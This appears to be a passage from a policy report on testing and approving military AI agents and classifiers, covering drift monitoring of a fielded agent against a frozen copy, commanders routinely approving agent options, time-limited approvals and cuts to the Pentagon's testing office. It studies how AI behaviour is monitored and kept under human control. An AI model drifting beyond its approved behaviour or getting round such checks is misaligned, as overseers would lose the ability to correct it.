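The last approach is to measure how much results vary between runs. Testers give the agent the same task many times, with the same model, tools and starting memory. Variation can build up quickly over a long task. If each of 20 steps has an independent 1% chance of an error that makes the task fail, the agent completes the task 82% of the time.

Measuring this variation also keeps testers from drawing false conclusions about later changes. Suppose the agent counts the missiles correctly in 45 of 50 runs at approval and in 41 of 50 a month later. That fall of eight percentage points could be due to chance. However, the measurement covers only the starting memory that the testers used, and an agent in service accumulates more memory every day.

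Richard and colleagues propose claims for the first three clusters but don't assess supervisability. Supervisability depends on the operator as well as the system, so testing it requires experiments with people, which their review did not cover. They also argue that nobody can judge whether operators trust an agent appropriately until its normal performance is known.

This is a serious gap for Agent Network, whose main public safeguard is that commanders make every decision. Commanders may approve options because the options are good or because approval has become routine, so a high approval rate doesn't show that the safeguard works. Testers could insert faulty options during exercises and count how many the commanders reject.

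### Approval with an expiry date

Some evidence about an agent can only come from using it, so Richard and colleagues treat fielding as a continuing decision. The approval would state when the evidence behind it stops being valid and who is responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

Approval for the naval agent might last 90 days, but it would end sooner if the developer replaced the model, someone connected a new tool or agent, or the agent's behaviour moved outside a set range. To check for changes in behaviour, the programme could keep a frozen copy of the agent with the memory it had at approval, and give both versions the same sample of live reports. Suppose they agree on, say, 97% of contacts in the first week and 85% in the tenth. If that drop is larger than normal variation between runs, the accumulated memory has probably changed the fielded agent's behaviour. An analyst still has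 to find out which version is right, since the fielded agent may have learned something useful.

Not every change needs a new approval. Richard and colleagues point to US rules for medical devices, which let a regulator authorise a limited range of changes in advance. A similar plan for an air defence classifier might allow retraining on new drone recordings if recall on every older threat stays within two percentage points of its previous value. Adding a new kind of sensor would still need a new approval.

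Beyrodt's doubts about continuous operational testing also apply to frequent renewals, because crews, targets and test ranges are scarce. If approvals come up for renewal faster than testers can run tests, officials may start extending them without new evidence. An approval could also expire during an attack, when switching off a working defence might be more dangerous than relying on outdated evidence. A programme can reduce that danger by deciding beforehand what happens at expiry. For example, the system could return to an earlier version, or the agent could be limited to displaying raw sensor reports.

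Continuing approval could also become an excuse to field a system too early and let its users discover the faults. According to slides from a 2023 conference of NDIA, a US defence industry association, the services might field AI before testers could define and carry out adequate tests. Monitoring after release doesn't remove that danger, because operators may not learn that the system has missed a missile until the missile explodes.

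Nobody has established how large a change in behaviour should end an approval, which Richard and colleagues call a primary unresolved issue. Too tight a limit would force constant retesting over harmless variation, while a loose one would let the agent drift far from what the testers approved. Until there are data linking changes in behaviour to actual failures, an approval's expiry date will rest on judgement about how long to trust old evidence.

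## Are the tests carried out as the rules intend?

Rules about independent datasets and realistic trials help only if somebody outside the programme checks that testers follow them. In the United States, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which lost most of its staff in 2025, is responsible for much of this checking.

Congress created DOT&E in 1983 after scandals that included rifles malfunctioning in Vietnam and failed tests of the Sergeant York, an air defence gun, according to an August 2026 letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). The armed services run their own operational tests, but DOT&E approves the test plans of major programmes, judges whether the testing was adequate, and reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. By law, the director must be chosen without regard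 to political affiliation, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Dr. Amy Henninger*. DOT&E cannot stop a programme, officials told CNN in a story carried by KTVZ, so its influence depends on its findings and on who reads them.

### A smaller testing office

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilian and 15 military staff. His memorandum, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), gave contracting officers seven days to end all contractor support and made DOT&E wait 60 days before asking for any of it back. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found redundant functions and others that the law didn't require, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year. Warren and Norcross complain that, as of May 2026, the department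 had provided no justification for the reorganisation.

DOT&E had 126 authorised civilian posts before the order, so the cut was 76%. Other published figures differ because some posts were vacant. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports that 106 of the posts were filled. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives a total of 94 people, 82 of them civilians, and describes the cut as more than half.

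GAO, Congress's auditor, examined the results. The table, from its *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), shows the number of authorised civilian posts in each part of the office.

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
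| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The May column omits 37 of the 126 posts. Some may have belonged to two directorates that the reorganisation abolished, one of which covered missile defence, according to Military Times. The space and strategic warfare area, which presumably took over that work, fell to three posts and then recovered to nine.

Action officers, who assess individual weapons, told GAO that they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. Military Times reports that electronic warfare was one of the gaps in expertise, which is a serious problem for air defence because someone has to judge whether a test included enough jamming. The office also lost access to test data for about two months when contractor support ended, because a contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, managed the database.

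The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after four years at 237 or more. The staff cut doesn't explain every removal, because some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended. DOT&E decided that others no longer needed oversight. Even with the shorter list, each authorised civilian post had about 3.8 programmes to cover in January 2026, up from 2.1 before the order.

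### Programmes that take the fast route

The middle tier of acquisition is a procurement route that lets a service prototype or field a weapon quickly by skipping some of the usual steps. In February 2026, only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on this route were on DOT&E's oversight list, according to the Military Times account of GAO's audit. Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 specifically to oversee more of these programmes.

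The Pentagon's manual still requires the services to test the other 95 or so programmes, but DOT&E isn't routinely checking whether they follow it. Action officers told GAO they feared that services could choose the fast route to avoid some operational and live fire tests, though GAO did not report that any service had done so. No count from before May 2025 has been published, so we can't tell from the 15 how much of the gap the staff cut caused. Another, older cause is that the law doesn't explicitly require DOT&E to oversee these programmes. GAO asked Congress to consider whether it should.

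GAO found a greater risk that troops will receive weapons with undocumented faults. It did not identify a weapon where this had happened, but such faults would be hard for an auditor to find. Much of its evidence comes from action officers, who had lost colleagues to the cuts and had reason to dislike them, but they are also best placed to notice a test that nobody reviewed.

The smaller office has continued to publish unwelcome findings. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), published in March 2026, contains the missile defence assessment that found the simulations inadequate. Almost eight of the twelve months it covers came before Hegseth's order, so the next annual report will be a better test of what an office with 45 posts can do.

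### The withdrawn reports

On 30 July 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its public website. Its publications page now offers only the current oversight list, which readers need a government-issued access card to open, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group.

Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that an official told Federal News Network that foreign adversaries could use AI to turn the reports into detailed profiles of US military weaknesses. This argument has some merit. One report might mention that a radar has trouble with a certain kind of jamming, and another might list the ships that carry it. Each fact may be harmless alone, but software can now connect thousands of them with little effort.

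The removal was a weak way to prevent this. As of 17 August, many of the files were still on the department's website for anyone who knew the address, and POGO had copied them to its own archive. A foreign intelligence service would already have had 25 years to download them. Withholding future reports would protect more, but it would conflict with the law. Congress requires an annual report that is unclassified and free of restrictions on distribution, and a separate statute requires the Pentagon to post its reports to Congress on a public website. POGO concludes that the removal appears illegal. Warren and Norcross asked for the reports back and set a deadline of 26 August for answers.

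The Pentagon has kept such a report off its website before, though reporters and the public could still get it on paper. Tom Christie, who directed the office from 2001 to 2005, told the Center for Public Integrity that the thinking was "why advertise that our weapons don't work". Christie wanted the reports back online and pointed out that the law already allows a classified version for sensitive details.

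The reports matter because they let people outside government check claims about missile defence. The public knows from them, for example, that the Missile Defense Agency withdrew funding from its simulation of the whole system. Contractors and the armed services are unlikely to volunteer such facts.

### Vacancies in responsible AI

A separate office, the Responsible AI Division, is supposed to help the services build safe, trustworthy AI. It is part of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), whose officials told GAO that the division's task was to build trust through assessment, testing and monitoring (GAO, *Artificial Intelligence*, 14 October 2026). Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the division had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February.

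Officials told GAO that more hiring was unlikely while the CDAO restructured. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished as of April. The council in which the services coordinate this work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that during that gap, Air Force officials who were setting up their own oversight had trouble obtaining other organisations' practices. The division's vacancies leave fewer people to turn broad principles into something a tester can measure, but they don't mean that a missile classifier went untested, because the division doesn't approve weapons.

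GAO also surveyed ten military organisations in the summer of 2025, asking each about one use of AI. Seven expected continuous monitoring of the system's output after deployment, and three didn't know whether there would be any. Six had identified operational risks and four had not. Ten cases can't represent the 378 uses of AI that the department had counted by February 2026, and the survey covered much besides defensive weapons. The Air Force respondent said that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. This bears directly on the test rules, because testers who can't see the training data can't check whether it included a test example.

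The department accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. Since GAO audits the US government, its findings don't show whether British, Israeli, Indian or Ukrainian testers have enough staff or independence.

### Testing in the 2026 AI strategy

The Department of War's AI strategy (2026), which Hegseth issued on 9 January, treats speed as the main goal. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but the strategy gives no estimate of either risk. Alignment usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people want from it.

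Hegseth told the CDAO to arrange for the newest commercial models to reach users within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. The deadline is for general-purpose models, such as chatbots and the agents built on them, so an air defence battery wouldn't have to replace its radar classifier every month. But the tightest deadline now applies to generative AI, which the manual on operational testing doesn't cover. Agent Network, the set of agents for battle management, is one of the strategy's seven leading projects.

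The strategy's passage on testing is ambiguous. Hegseth called for the department to eliminate "blockers" to data sharing, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting and other policies that slow fielding. This could mean removing whatever holds up testing, such as a shortage of ranges, or it could mean treating the tests as an obstacle. In a speech that month, quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth again spoke of barriers to testing and called them "operational risks". Both readings remain possible, so officials can cite the strategy to support either shorter tests or more money for test ranges.

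A new Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. That seems to include much of what protects the quality of AI tests. The board can't waive DOT&E's approval of the operational test plans of major programmes, because federal law requires it. But it could apparently excuse a programme from the independent test dataset, the data cards and the attacks on the model, which a departmental manual requires, and from the senior review of autonomous weapons, which a departmental directive requires.

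The CDAO must measure how fast projects deploy, how much people use them and how they affect missions. Future funding depends mainly on usage and mission effect. Neither can replace error rates, because crews may use a warning tool constantly if it is the only one they have, and a measure of mission effect would include missed missiles only if somebody counted them.

### The case for fielding faster

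GAO has also criticised slow testing. Its *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025) reports that 79 major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version, up from 10 years in 2019. After that long, a defence may be designed against drones that the enemy no longer flies.

GAO found that test policies for the procurement routes with the most spending mostly did not require early involvement of testers or repeated rounds of testing. Officials at the Air Force Test Center said that testers had historically kept their findings to themselves until they had signed the final report, so engineers could spend months building on a faulty design. Developers and operational testers can also duplicate each other's tests. If a developer jams a radar in a March test and the operational testers can't use the recordings, they may have to book the same range in September.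 GAO notes that sharing data between the two groups can reduce the amount of operational testing needed at the end.

The case for deploying quickly is strongest when a base has no defence. Suppose ten drones a week attack it, and an untested turret might stop between two and eight of them. Even if it stopped only two, waiting six months for a full operational test would let through about 50 drones that the turret could have stopped, so it makes sense to deploy the turret and test it in use. The answer changes if airliners or friendly helicopters fly nearby, since a bad classifier could then do more harm than no turret, or if the base already has a working defence that the turret would replace. Hegseth's general formula, "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", which Military Times quotes from a speech in November 2025, fits the undefended base much better than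 the other two cases.

Having fewer independent testers won't necessarily speed up the delivery of weapons. GAO compares testing to the canary in a coal mine, because programmes often begin with unrealistic plans and tests reveal the problems years later. Testing then appears to have caused the delay. Skipping the test would shorten the planned schedule but leave the fault in the weapon.

### The case for independent testers

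A service that has promised a weapon by a certain date has a reason to accept a weak test result. Defense News reports that Congress put DOT&E in charge of live fire testing in 1986, after allegations that the Army had misled lawmakers about the Bradley Fighting Vehicle's performance. An outside office can also compare programmes across the services, which officials cite in response to the charge that it is redundant.

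Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield for the United States, will test this arrangement. According to CNN, it is expected to include more than 100 programmes. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, told Military Times that it was "suspicious" to gut the testing office before proposing a huge increase in spending, and predicted that the shield's space-based interceptors would do badly in realistic tests. The department denied that the cuts had anything to do with Golden Dome, and no public evidence establishes such a motive. Whatever the motive, DOT&E already lacked the tools to assess today's missile defences as a whole, and Golden Dome would connect far more parts.

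Both sides want testing to start earlier and to use more software. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, recommends that testers talk to developers from the start, when errors are cheapest to fix, and that the Pentagon give everyone the same validated simulation tools. The 2026 strategy includes a project to speed up simulation. Defense One (2025) reports that Amy Henninger, who became DOT&E's director in March 2026, told senators at her confirmation hearing that she wanted "automation everywhere", but not at the expense of live testing.

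They disagree about how many independent people this takes and whether the public should see the results. Automation can replace much of the labour of running a classifier on recordings. It helps less with judging whether the recordings resemble the enemy's missiles, or with running a trial with a tired crew and a broken radio. Early involvement could require more testers, because each would follow a programme for years instead of arriving at the end.

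Congress supported DOT&E in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which requires the secretary to request enough money for the office to carry out its duties. Lawmakers also asked the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganisation had affected testing. It had not done so by May 2026, and in June it was still comparing its workload with its staffing.
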